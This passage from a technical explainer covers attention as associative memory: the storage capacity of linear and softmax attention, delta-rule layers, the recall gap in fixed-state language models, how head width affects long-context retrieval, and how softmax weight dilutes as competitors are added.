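Each term vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entries are the products of each entry of the value with each entry of the key's features. In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen described a memory built from a sum of such matrices and called it a correlation matrix memory. The matrix of the classical Hopfield network is the special case in which each pattern is both key and value.

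In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues used this step to run a transformer as a recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size state at each token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ, zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ), output = Sₜφ(qₜ) / (zₜ·φ(qₜ))

In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that these equations, apart from the division, match a design from the early 1990s in which one network learns to write the weights of another.

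Many later models drop the division and use the keys themselves as features. A head whose keys and values have 64 entries each then stores 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. A softmax head with keys and values of the same size stores that many after 32 tokens.

The three-key example shows how compression can introduce errors. If the matrix holds only items 1 and 2, whose keys are at right angles, the query (1, 0) returns item 1's value, (1, 3), exactly. Adding item 3, with key (−1, 0) and value (4, 1), changes the result to (1, 3) − (4, 1) = (−3, 2). Schlag and colleagues point out that some key-value pairs must interfere in this way once the matrix holds more than d of them.

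### Signal and noise with random keys

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* estimates how quickly this interference builds up. Let the query equal the stored key kᵢ, and ignore the denominator. The output is then

κ(kᵢ, kᵢ) vᵢ + Σ κ(kⱼ, kᵢ) vⱼ, with the sum over all j ≠ i

The first term is the signal and the second is the noise. Assume that all entries of the keys and values are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Different values are then at right angles on average, so the squared lengths of the noise terms simply add up. With N items, the squared length of the noise divided by that of the signal is about

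N · (average of κ(kⱼ, kᵢ)²) / κ(kᵢ, kᵢ)²

For the linear kernel, a key's dot product with itself is about d, while its dot product with a random other key has mean 0 and variance d. With N stored keys, the ratio of noise variance to squared signal is therefore Nd/d², or N/d.

For the exponential kernel exp(x·y/τ), where τ is 1/β, the squared signal is about exp(2d/τ). If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance d, the average of exp(2X/τ) is exp(2d/τ²). The ratio is therefore

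N / exp(2d(τ − 1)/τ²)

With d = 64 and the standard τ = 8, the exponent is 14. Noise equals signal at 64 items for the linear kernel and at about 1.2 million for the exponential kernel. Setting negative dot products to zero raises the linear kernel's limit only to 128, so most of the exponential kernel's advantage comes from its steepness rather than its positive weights.

The figure of 1.2 million depends on a lenient criterion, which requires only that the signal match the noise. With the same kind of keys, the target's weight falls to one half at about 1,800 items. At 1.2 million it is only 0.15%, and the signal matches the noise only because the other items' random values mostly cancel. The softmax denominator does not affect the signal-to-noise ratio, but it shrinks the whole output to about 0.2% of a typical value's length. Even a modest component shared by all the values would overwhelm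 the signal.

A fixed matrix can't provide this capacity at a reasonable size, because the exponential kernel has infinitely many features. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* reports that powers beyond about the eighth don't matter at the numerical precision of its experiments. But for keys with 64 entries, the powers up to the eighth already give about 12 billion distinct features. Softmax attention avoids building these features by storing the keys and values themselves. Its memory grows as a result, but this makes it practical to use the steep kernel, which reduces interference.

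### When the keys are not random

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, replace random keys with measured ones. They use R random features to approximate a kernel K that equals 1 for identical keys. If the values are random, the cosine similarity between the retrieved and the stored value is about

1 / √(1 + (N − 1)/R + Σ K(kᵢ, kⱼ)²), with the sum over all j ≠ i

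Adding features reduces the middle term but not the last one, which depends on how much the keys overlap. For embeddings from ResNet50, an image classifier, the overlap limited the average similarity to about 0.65, even with infinitely many features. Whitening the embeddings, which removes correlations between their entries and equalizes the entries' variances, raised the limit to about 1, even though the researchers also cut the embeddings from 2,048 entries to 256. The number of dimensions alone is therefore a poor guide to capacity.

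Their tests used image embeddings, not attention heads, but overlap matters for heads too. *KeyDiff* found that the keys in a trained softmax head mostly share one direction. A vector common to all the keys has no effect on the softmax weights, but in unnormalized linear attention it adds a multiple of the sum of all values to the output. A linear layer therefore has to learn keys that are spread out more evenly.

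### Why trained layers recall more than d pairs

A model often only has to choose the right answer from a list, so it doesn't need to reproduce a value accurately. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this criterion for n random key–target pairs stored in a d × d matrix. Retrieval succeeds if, for every key, the matching target scores higher than all n − 1 others.

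A short argument gives the threshold. If the matching score is about 1, the competing scores have a standard deviation of about √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is typically √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. Setting this equal to 1 gives

d² = 2n ln n

Barnfield and colleagues prove that, as d grows, a matrix that retrieves every pair exists if d² is above this threshold but not if it is below. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reached the same threshold with a simplified model that draws new competing targets for each key. At d = 64, the threshold corresponds to about 350 pairs instead of 64. This limit is for the best possible matrix, which may depend on all the pairs at once. For the plain sum of outer products, the proof guarantees success only when d² is above 8n ln n, which allows about 110 pairs at d = 64.

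Under this criterion, capacity scales mainly with d², the number of entries in the matrix, rather than with d. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found the same pattern in trained models, using a version of associative recall in which the repeated keys appear among filler tokens. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them values, linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 entries in its state, for states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 entries. Changing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, or dividing the state among more heads, usually made little difference.

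With a vocabulary of 32,768, the trained models stored one pair per 36 entries. The threshold argument explains most of this drop in capacity. It gives a limit of one pair per 2 ln V entries when the model chooses among V values, or about one pair per 17 entries for 4,096 values. The trained models reached roughly half that limit. The argument predicts that quadrupling V lowers capacity by 14%, and Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a drop of 11%.

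They then applied the rule to the larger layers of their language models. Each layer had eight heads with 128 × 128 matrices, or 131,072 entries in all, so by the rule it should recall about 3,600 pairs. When they trained single layers of this size on 4,096 pairs, linear attention recalled 3,018 and DeltaNet, a variant described below, recalled 3,442. A softmax layer of the same width would need 131,072 numbers to store the keys and values of 64 tokens. The fixed state can therefore hold far more pairs in the same space, if some wrong answers are acceptable.

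These results are good evidence that state size limits recall. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs increased, which is what one would expect from growing interference.

### Overwriting instead of adding

Plain linear attention can't replace an old entry. Suppose the matrix holds items 1 and 2, and the layer then stores a second value, (5, 1), under the key (1, 0). Without normalization, the query (1, 0) returns the sum of the old and new values, (6, 4). Softmax attention returned their average, and a dictionary returned only the new value.

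The delta rule lets the matrix behave more like a dictionary. It dates from work by Widrow and Hoff in 1960, according to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), and Schlag and colleagues applied it to linear attention. The layer first retrieves what the matrix currently returns for the new key. It then writes only the difference between the new value and that result:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + s (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

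The model computes the write strength s, between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the key has length one and s = 1, the new value completely replaces the old one, so the query in the example returns (5, 1).

Overwriting still affects similar keys. If the new key were 60 degrees from (1, 0), half of the correction would carry over to the query (1, 0). Later writes can therefore damage earlier entries. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, DeltaNet copied 88% of the tokens in the first eighth correctly and 93% of those in the last eighth.

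*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) made it possible to train delta-rule layers on many positions at once. Most recent designs combine the rule with some form of fading, and variants of Gated DeltaNet are now common in deployed models.

| Layer | What happens to the old matrix | What the layer writes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Nothing | The new value |
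| Gated linear attention (GLA) | Each entry of the key space fades at its own rate | The new value |
| DeltaNet | Nothing | The difference from what the matrix returns |
| Gated DeltaNet | The whole matrix fades | The difference from what the matrix returns |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | Each entry of the key space fades at its own rate | The difference from what the matrix returns |

Fading can waste memory. In the copying test, plain linear attention got 91% of the tokens right and DeltaNet 90%, but KDA got only 48%. In 44% of KDA's key entries, the stored information lost half its strength in less than one token. Yet KDA predicted ordinary text best of the four fixed-state layers, so the layer that stores information best is not necessarily the best at predicting text.

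The delta rule also works with a steeper kernel. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* proposes DeltaFormer, which keeps all its keys but, before storing each value, subtracts what the memory already returns for its key. One such layer learned to track swaps among five objects, while ordinary transformers in the same experiment did not. In a harder version with 128-dimensional keys, accuracy with a linear kernel fell sharply as the number of objects rose beyond 128. Accuracy fell much less with a kernel that rounded the dot products, which suggests that removing small overlaps may be enough, without an exponential.

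### The recall gap in language models

Earlier studies found that fixed-state models were worse than softmax transformers at associative recall, even when the two predicted text about equally well overall (Arora et al., 2023; Jelassi et al., 2024; Waleffe et al., 2024). Lindqvist and Orvieto tested whether this is still true of newer designs. They trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, with a context of 4,096 tokens. The models differed only in the attention layer.

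The evaluation used 16 million unseen tokens, of which 1.7% were recall tokens, where recall should help. A recall token completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already appeared in the same context but is rare in the training corpus, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the pair. The table gives the softmax model's loss in nats (minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct token) and the extra loss of the other models.

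| Tokens | Softmax | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recall tokens | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| All recall tokens | 0.89 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Recall tokens, pair last seen under 512 tokens ago | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Recall tokens, pair last seen at least 512 tokens ago | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |

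A gap of 0.12 to 0.22 nats means the softmax model typically gave the correct token 13 to 25% more probability. Because recall tokens are so rare, the gap adds at most 0.004 nats to the average loss and barely changes overall measures of text prediction.

The gap was largest when the text supplied an exact cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto also looked at rare tokens whose second occurrence came at least 512 tokens after the first. The fixed-state models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse when the same token preceded both occurrences, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats worse when the preceding tokens differed. Softmax attention is therefore most useful when it acts most literally as a lookup table, where a repeated key should return what followed it before.

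Question answering showed the same pattern. The researchers replaced the answers in TriviaQA documents with random words, so the models could get the replacements only from the context. The softmax model gave the replacement 16% of the time when asked the original question, and KDA gave it 14% of the time. When the prompt instead repeated the four words before the answer, the figures rose to 74% and 60%.

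### Storage is only part of the problem

A single layer of these language models can learn to recall thousands of pairs, nearly as many as there are tokens in the context, so a full memory need not be the cause of the gap in ordinary text. To check this, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained models a passage followed by a copy of it and measured how well the models predicted the copy.

With 2,048-token passages, the softmax model got 95% of the tokens right and DeltaNet got 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet got about 50%, hardly better than it did without having seen the passage. After training on copying, the same model got 99.8% with the same state size. But its accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49% to 22%, so training on copying alone is not a practical solution.

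The researchers then tried two milder changes during the last 20% of ordinary training. The first copied passages averaging 64 tokens to later places in the same context, until about 10% of the text was repeated. The second gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with distant context. To find them, the researchers compared the model's prediction given the full context with its prediction given at most 512 tokens. If the full context improved the log probability by more than 1 nat, the token's weight became the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 5.

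The next table covers recall tokens whose pair last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. All figures are differences in nats from the softmax model with standard training.

| Training | Softmax | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Repeated passages | −0.02 | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| Reweighted loss | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
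| Both | −0.37 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

With both changes, every fixed-state model did better than the standard softmax model at these distances. But the changes also improved softmax attention, and the fixed-state models were still 0.22 to 0.34 nats worse than a softmax model trained the same way. The changes therefore removed only about a third of the original gap. At shorter distances the gap hardly changed.

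The changes also made general text prediction somewhat worse. With both changes in place throughout training, KDA's accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose from 21% to 49%, close to the standard softmax model's 52%. A softmax model that had both changes only at the end of training reached 65%.

Training therefore accounts for a substantial part of the recall gap. The rest could come from the limited state or from the difficulty of learning sharp retrieval with a linear kernel. These experiments don't separate the two.

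### How much of the advantage comes from the exponential?

Softmax attention differs from a fixed-state model in both its kernel and its amount of memory, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of either. At 4,096 tokens, a softmax layer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's models stores 64 times as many numbers as a fixed-state layer. In *State Space Attention*, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) made a fairer comparison using a model that keeps a limited number of exact keys and values, reads them with softmax attention, and learns which older passages to discard.

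One of their tests, multi-hop induction, requires a model to find the previous occurrence of a token, move to a related token, and repeat this up to 16 times. At a similar memory size, their model got 99.65% right and matched ordinary transformers, while Gated DeltaNet did not. The whole sequence fitted into the model's memory, so the test measured how well the memory stores and reads items, not what it discards. Gated DeltaNet did slightly better at copying a marked passage from a sequence of 3,072 tokens, scoring 100% against 98.7%. The rest of that sequence was noise, which a recurrent state can learn to ignore. Exact storage with a softmax can therefore be better even when memory is limited, but not for every kind of recall.

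None of this confirms the figure of 1.2 million items. Experiments with trained softmax models cover far fewer, such as the 4,096 pairs that Brösamle's small models recalled. Other problems may appear long before interference does. After training on copies of up to 4,096 tokens, Lindqvist and Orvieto's softmax model copied passages of that length perfectly but got only 3% right at 8,192 tokens. DeltaNet still got 62% right at 16,384. Such an abrupt failure beyond the training length suggests a problem with the softmax model's position encoding rather than a crowded memory.

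The average logit range in Gemma 2B, 5.7, is also smaller than the formula requires. Even if every competitor's logit were 5.7 below the target's and the competitors' values were random, noise would equal signal at e^(2 × 5.7), or about 90,000 items. To hold 1.2 million items by the same criterion, a head would need a range of at least 7, and considerably more if its competitors' logits varied as much as those of random keys.

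## Does the width of a head limit what it can retrieve?

The estimate of 1.2 million items was for keys with 64 entries, and such estimates rise very quickly as heads get wider. Suppose a head has d entries per key, the standard β, and random keys whose entries are about 1 in size. The target's weight then falls to one half at about exp(√d − ½) items, by the same calculation that gave 1,800 items for 64 entries. If the query points 45 degrees away from its target, the head can hold only as many items as a head half as wide whose query points directly at its target.

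| Entries per key | Items at half weight, perfect query | Items at half weight, query 45 degrees off |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50,000 | 1,800 |
| 256 | 5.4 million | 50,000 |
| 512 | 4 billion | 5.4 million |

By this estimate, a head of width 256 can easily find one item among 4,096 tokens, even with a poor query, so widening it to 512 should not improve retrieval at that length. With good queries, the extra width should not help at 262,144 tokens either.

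### Fewer, wider heads

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained language models from scratch with heads 128, 256 or 512 entries wide. They halved the number of heads each time they doubled the width, which kept the number of attention parameters, the attention computation and the memory for keys and values the same. They changed the heads only in the quarter of the layers that attended to the whole text. The other layers attended to just the last 512 tokens. In each full-attention layer, the models with 0.6 billion parameters had 16, 8 or 4 heads, and those with 3 billion had 32, 16 or 8.

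Training used 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then 8 billion in sequences of 262,144. The larger models were then fine-tuned on a final 1 billion tokens. The retrieval test was RULER, with 13 tasks at seven lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. Most of these tasks require finding facts hidden in a long text. In the table, ± is the standard deviation across three training runs, and all scores are out of 100.

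| Model and test | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, RULER after long-text training | 31.3 ± 7.8 | 35.5 ± 3.6 | 41.2 ± 5.9 |
| 3B, RULER after long-text training (one run) | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| 3B, RULER after fine-tuning (same run) | 48.3 | 51.8 | 58.5 |
| 3B, eight short tests after fine-tuning (same run) | 49.7 | 48.6 | 50.5 |

The widest heads had the highest average RULER score at every length, including 4,096 tokens, though not the highest score on every task. In the 3B models after long-text training, almost all of the improvement came between widths of 256 and 512, where the storage estimate predicts the least improvement. Scores on short tests of skills such as common sense and reading comprehension showed no clear trend with width. Width also hardly affected how well the models predicted text in training.

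The averages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The three small models with 128-entry heads scored 25.5, 28.2 and 40.1, and the three with 512-entry heads scored 35.6, 40.8 and 47.3, so the ranges overlap. The 10-point gap between their means is only about 1.8 times its standard error. Tokui and colleagues trained each 3B configuration once, and if large models vary between runs as much as small ones, chance could plausibly produce a good part of the 15-point gap. Still, the gap favors wider heads at both model sizes, so they probably have an advantage, though its size is very uncertain.

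### Keys matter more than values

Changing the width also changed the number of heads, so either could explain the result. Two further 0.6B designs help separate the two effects because they have 8 heads per full-attention layer, like the ordinary model with 256-entry heads.

| Query and key width | Value width | RULER score |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512 | 31.3 ± 2.6 |
| 256 | 256 | 35.5 ± 3.6 |
| 512 | 128 | 37.8 ± 4.2 |

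With the number of heads fixed, the average rose as the keys got wider, even though the values got narrower. The two designs with unequal widths have slightly more parameters. This suggests that the limit is finding the right position rather than carrying information back from it.

Two design choices could make key width especially important in these models. The position encoding rotates 64 entries of each query and key at every width, and the remaining entries can match content regardless of distance. The narrowest heads, with width 128, have 64 of these unrotated entries, and the widest, with width 512, have 448, so four times the width gives seven times as many. The models also normalise every query and key to a length of √d, then rescale each entry by a learned factor. Without the rescaling, the largest possible logit is 11.3 at width 128 and 22.6 at width 512. The storage estimate already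 includes the increase in the largest logit, but not the increase in unrotated entries.

Measurements of existing models make it more surprising that wider keys help. *Loki* found that the queries and keys in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B vary mostly along a small number of directions, whereas the values vary along nearly all of theirs.

*Loki* (2024) counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance, so the remaining 10% could still matter for retrieval. But *Unshackling Context Length* (2025) used shortened queries and keys to choose which tokens a Llama model attends to, and its score on a set of long-text tasks changed by only 0.39. If trained heads don't use all their dimensions, extra storage space is unlikely to be the reason wider heads do better.

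### Storing items and addressing them

The storage estimate assumes that the query already points at its target. A transformer has to compute that query from the current token's vector, using the same matrix for every token and every text. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studies how many relations between tokens the query and key matrices can encode.

The task has m items, each with a fixed vector of D entries, and a list of m′ directed relations between them. A relation might link a country to its capital. The context can be any subset of the items. For each item in the context, the layer must find the related items that are also there. Adler measures a layer's size by its total key width, which is the number of heads times the number of entries per key.

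A counting argument gives a minimum. With a total key width of W, the query and key matrices together contain 2DW numbers. If each has b bits, they can distinguish at most about 2^(2bDW) lists of relations. The number of possible lists is the number of ways to choose m′ of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so W must be at least of order

(m′/D) · log(m²/m′)

The required width therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of relations. Adler also proves a version for numbers of unlimited precision, provided the scores of true and false relations stay a fixed distance apart and the weights and item vectors are bounded.

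The exponential capacity reappears if every item has its own dimension, so that D = m. The matrices then have m rows, so they can hold a separate random signature of +1s and −1s for each item. Each item's key can be its signature, and each query can be the signature of its target. With d entries per key, the right key scores d and the others typically score about √d, so d only needs to grow like log m.

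Language models have far more possible tokens than entries per token vector, so the vectors overlap and each signature leaks into the others. In Adler's construction, the leakage in a head that serves B targets has a size of about (B/D)√(d log m). It has to stay well below the correct score d, which requires

d ≥ constant · (B/D)² · log m

If each of m items has one target, a single head that handles all of them needs a width that grows as (m/D)² log m. Dividing the targets among m/D heads reduces each head's width to about log m and the total to (m/D) log m. With eight times as many items as dimensions, the single head therefore needs about eight times the total width, even though no query needs to attend to more than one place. Adler shows this only for one type of construction, so a different single-head construction might need less width.

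These formulas apply to a simplified layer that takes the highest score from any head. In Adler's experiments with that layer, the smallest total width that worked was about 1.19 · m log m / D, close to the theoretical rate. The softmax version needs an extra factor of log m because the margin has to exceed the logarithm of the context length, and dividing by √d leaves a margin of only about √d.

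Adler also trained a complete transformer layer on 6,144 items, using frozen 768-entry token vectors from GPT-2. The layer had to learn a fixed successor for each item, find the pair in the context containing that successor, and return the pair's other member. With a total key width of 512, models with several heads came close to perfect accuracy, while single-head models either failed completely or stalled at about 81%. At a total width of 64, however, eight heads of 8 entries each were too narrow.

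### When one wide head is better

The addressing account explains why width can matter long before storage runs out. But it implies that many narrow heads should work better under a fixed budget, whereas Tokui and colleagues found an advantage for a few wide ones. The type of relation may explain the difference. Adler's pairings are arbitrary, so different heads can each learn part of the list. Many RULER tasks instead require finding the fact attached to a name that appears in both the question and the text. For this, a head needs a general test of whether two vectors match, which is harder to divide among heads.

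*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) analyses such a test, in which the task is to return the stored vector closest to the query. The vectors are drawn uniformly from a sphere in D dimensions. One head of width D can do this as accurately as desired for any number of stored vectors, using the identity matrix for its comparisons. With heads of width r, much smaller than D, a single layer needs on the order of (D/r)^(1/ε) heads to reduce the relative squared error to ε. This holds even with only two stored vectors, so the number of stored vectors does not cause the limit. Each narrow head compares only a low-dimensional projection of the vectors, and adding up the heads' separate choices approximates a comparison of the whole vectors poorly.

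In the paper's experiments with standard transformers, even splitting one full-width head into two made the task much harder to learn. A second layer can reduce the number of narrow heads needed, at least for short contexts. The theorem also assumes that the vectors have no preferred directions. If the useful information lies in a few directions, as the measurements of Llama's queries and keys suggest, a narrow head loses less.

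This seems the best available explanation for why Adler's results and the RULER results support opposite conclusions, but nobody has tested it on the same models.

### Selecting several items at once

Some tasks require a head to attend to several positions and ignore the rest, but two dimensions are enough in principle to retrieve a single item. If 1,000 keys of length one are evenly spaced around a circle, a query equal to any key has its largest dot product with that key. The gap between this dot product and those of the neighbouring keys is only 0.00002, however, so giving the target a weight of 0.9 would require a β of about 150,000. Extra dimensions are useful because they allow larger gaps.

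In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) work out this trade-off for sets of k items out of n. All vectors have length one, and every selected item must score above zero by at least some margin, while every other item must score below zero by at least the same margin. For any n, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to make every set of k selectable, but the guaranteed margin is tiny. The largest margin possible in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k). Getting close to it takes on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, so the required width grows roughly in proportion to the number of items selected but only logarithmically with the number stored.

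Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, found the same pattern for attention itself. In their task, called sparse averaging, each position holds a vector and a list of q other positions, and the head must return the average of the vectors at those positions. A head can do this for N positions if its width is at least the dimension of the vectors plus a term of order q log N. If the width times the bits per number is less than a constant times q, no single head can do it accurately. The proof treats the query as a message that must specify which q positions to read, and a narrow query has too few bits to do so. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) points out that such results show what a head can represent but don't establish what training will find.

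The best-known numbers come from text search, where a system represents each document and each query by one vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, assume that vectors have length one and that every relevant document must outscore every other by 2γ. Queries for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and only so many points with that spacing fit on a sphere. The number of dimensions must be at least

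ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With a gap of γ = 0.1, selecting any 10 of 100,000 items takes at least 42 dimensions, and selecting any 100 of 1,000 takes at least 135. A 128-dimensional head therefore could not select any 100 of 1,000 using vectors of length one, although longer queries and keys would let it work with a smaller gap. Real texts also don't require a head to select every possible set, and several heads can each retrieve part of a set. These limits could explain why wide heads help with collecting many items, but not why they would help with finding one.

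### Good queries are hard to learn

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a search test with simple questions such as who likes apples. Each question has two correct documents, drawn from a group of 46 hidden among 50,000. Leading embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. The models still failed when the test included only the 46 documents, although 12 dimensions were enough when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers.

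The number of dimensions needed also depends on the training method. Bangachev and colleagues also adjusted vectors directly, but they used a different loss function from Weller and colleagues and succeeded with far fewer dimensions. Some limits that seem to come from the number of dimensions therefore come from the training method.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two more directly on 20 search datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched for the best possible query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these queries found at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with a small model's 768-entry vectors. Trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. On one group of datasets, the larger of two encoders, after fine-tuning, found 98% of the relevant documents for the training questions but only 25% for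 new ones.

These are search systems, and an attention head has an easier job in some ways, since its queries and keys come from the same network. But the results show that retrieval can fail even when the stored vectors are easy to separate. A head also has to produce the right query for a text it has never seen, which the capacity theorems don't cover.

### Why might wider heads help?

One possible reason is that real keys are much more alike than random ones. In a model that handles images and text, *KVCapsule* (2026) measured an average cosine similarity between different tokens' keys of 0.99 in the first layer, 0.87 in layer 10 and 0.66 in layer 20. For values it was between 0.30 and 0.40. The part that all keys share cancels in the softmax, so at a similarity of 0.87 only 13% of a key's squared length distinguishes it from the others. If queries and keys have length √d, a key's score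 can then exceed a typical competitor's by at most 4.1 at width 128 and 8.2 at width 512. By the margin rule, that is enough for half the weight against about 60 equal competitors at width 128 and 3,500 at width 512. Correlated keys could therefore make width matter even in short texts, unless the model learns to rescale its queries and keys.

Before the long-text training, Tokui and colleagues multiplied the logits of the 0.6B models by a factor that rises with position, reaching about 1.5 at 262,144 tokens. This raised the average scores by 8 to 12 points at every width, so the margins had been too small. But the gap between widths was small after this change, and most of the final gap appeared during the long-text training, when the models could adjust their own scaling. After that training, heads of width 256 and 512 also concentrated their attention about equally, though their scores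 differed. Insufficient sharpness therefore explains at most part of the gap.

Wider heads might instead make good queries and keys easier to learn. To test this, the researchers repeated the long-text training with all the query, key, value and output matrices frozen. They still trained the rest of the network, including the token vectors, the feed-forward layers and the rescaling of queries and keys.

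| 0.6B models, average RULER score | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before long-text training, with scaled logits | 29.1 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| After training with frozen attention matrices | 29.1 | 33.6 | 38.9 |
| After training everything | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |

Training the attention matrices added about 2 points at every width. The advantage of wide heads came almost entirely from changes elsewhere in the network, not from their own matrices being easier to adjust at this stage. Wide heads may still have helped during the first 100 billion tokens, when the models learned those matrices and most of their retrieval heads appeared. The results also varied a lot between runs. With the matrices frozen, scores changed by −5 to +7 points at width 128 and by +2 to +11 at width 512.

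Tokui and colleagues conclude that wider heads probably let the rest of the network adapt more effectively. They don't establish how, but the number of retrieval heads suggests a possible explanation. After full training, the small models had on average 7.0 retrieval heads out of 96 at the narrowest width, 8.3 out of 48 at the middle width and 6.3 out of 24 at the widest. The models with the widest heads thus had about as many retrieval heads as those with the narrowest, but each was four times as wide. A frozen head of width 128 compares tokens along at most 128 of the 1,024 directions in a token's vector, so changes in any other direction can't affect which tokens it attends to. A head of width 512 responds to up to half of all directions, which gives the other layers many more ways to improve its matches.

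If this is the reason, training only the attention matrices on long texts, with everything else frozen, should remove most of the extra advantage that wide heads gained at that stage.

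## How retrieval fails as competitors are added

Whatever the width of a head, each item added to its context takes some weight from the target, because every softmax weight is positive. Veličković and colleagues worked out where this leads if the logits stay within fixed limits. Suppose the largest of a head's n logits exceeds the smallest by R. The target's exponential is then at most e^R times the smallest one, and the denominator is at least n times the smallest one, so

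weight of any item ≤ e^R / n

If R stays fixed while the text grows, every weight shrinks towards zero, including the target's.

They also proved that R has a maximum in an ordinary transformer, however long the text is. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors entering the first layer lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map this region to another bounded one, and attention only averages vectors, which can't take them outside the region. Queries and keys therefore have a maximum length that doesn't depend on the length of the text, and this limits R. The theorem applies only to heads that attend to the whole text with a fixed β, which excludes heads that see only a window of recent tokens and models that raise β as the text grows.

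The proof uses only the softmax formula and the architecture, so it holds however one interprets attention. But it doesn't establish the length at which retrieval starts to fail. In Gemma 2B, on the code file of about 4,000 tokens mentioned earlier, R ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across heads. A head with the average R of 5.7 could give any one token at most about 7% of its weight. For the head with the largest R, this limit drops to one half only at about 5 million tokens. In Gemma 7B the largest R was 32.7, so the limit drops to one half only at hundreds of trillions of tokens. If R stays at these values in longer texts, the theorem alone doesn't predict that the sharpest heads will fail at any length in current use.

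Smaller models can fail much sooner. Veličković and colleagues trained a single head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. In larger sets the wrong item sometimes had the largest logit, so dilution caused only part of the drop.

### The strongest of many competitors

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this second problem. It assumes that the target's logit is at most γ and that the N competitors' logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It also assumes that the model's accuracy is no better than a base rate a₀ whenever the target's weight is below a threshold ρ.

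A single competitor with a logit of b = γ + ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) is enough to push the target's weight down to ρ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that all N competitors stay below b is Φ(b/σ)^N. Therefore

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) Φ(b/σ)^N

For example, if ρ = ½, then b = γ. If the target also leads the average competitor by 4 standard deviations, the chance that no competitor reaches the target's score is 97% among 1,000 competitors, 73% among 10,000 and 4% among 100,000. To keep the bound from falling, γ has to grow at least as fast as σ√(2 ln N), which rises slowly, from 3.7σ for 1,000 competitors to 5.3σ for a million.

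That margin is necessary but not sufficient, because the proof leaves out every competitor except the strongest. With σ = 1, as in the earlier calculation for random keys, the target needs γ = ln N + 0.5 to get half the weight, which is 7.4 for 1,000 competitors and 14.3 for a million. A target with γ = 5.3 among a million competitors would roughly match the strongest of them but get only about 0.01% of the weight. At a fixed temperature, the required margin therefore grows like ln N. The bound of Veličković and colleagues gives the same growth without assuming any distribution, since a weight of one half requires R to be at least ln(n/2).

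The square-root rule is enough only if the scores are so spread out that a few competitors dominate the sum. For normal scores, this happens once σ exceeds about √(2 ln N). Raising β scales all the logits and so widens the competitors' spread, which is why β need only grow like √(ln N) in the earlier Gaussian model.

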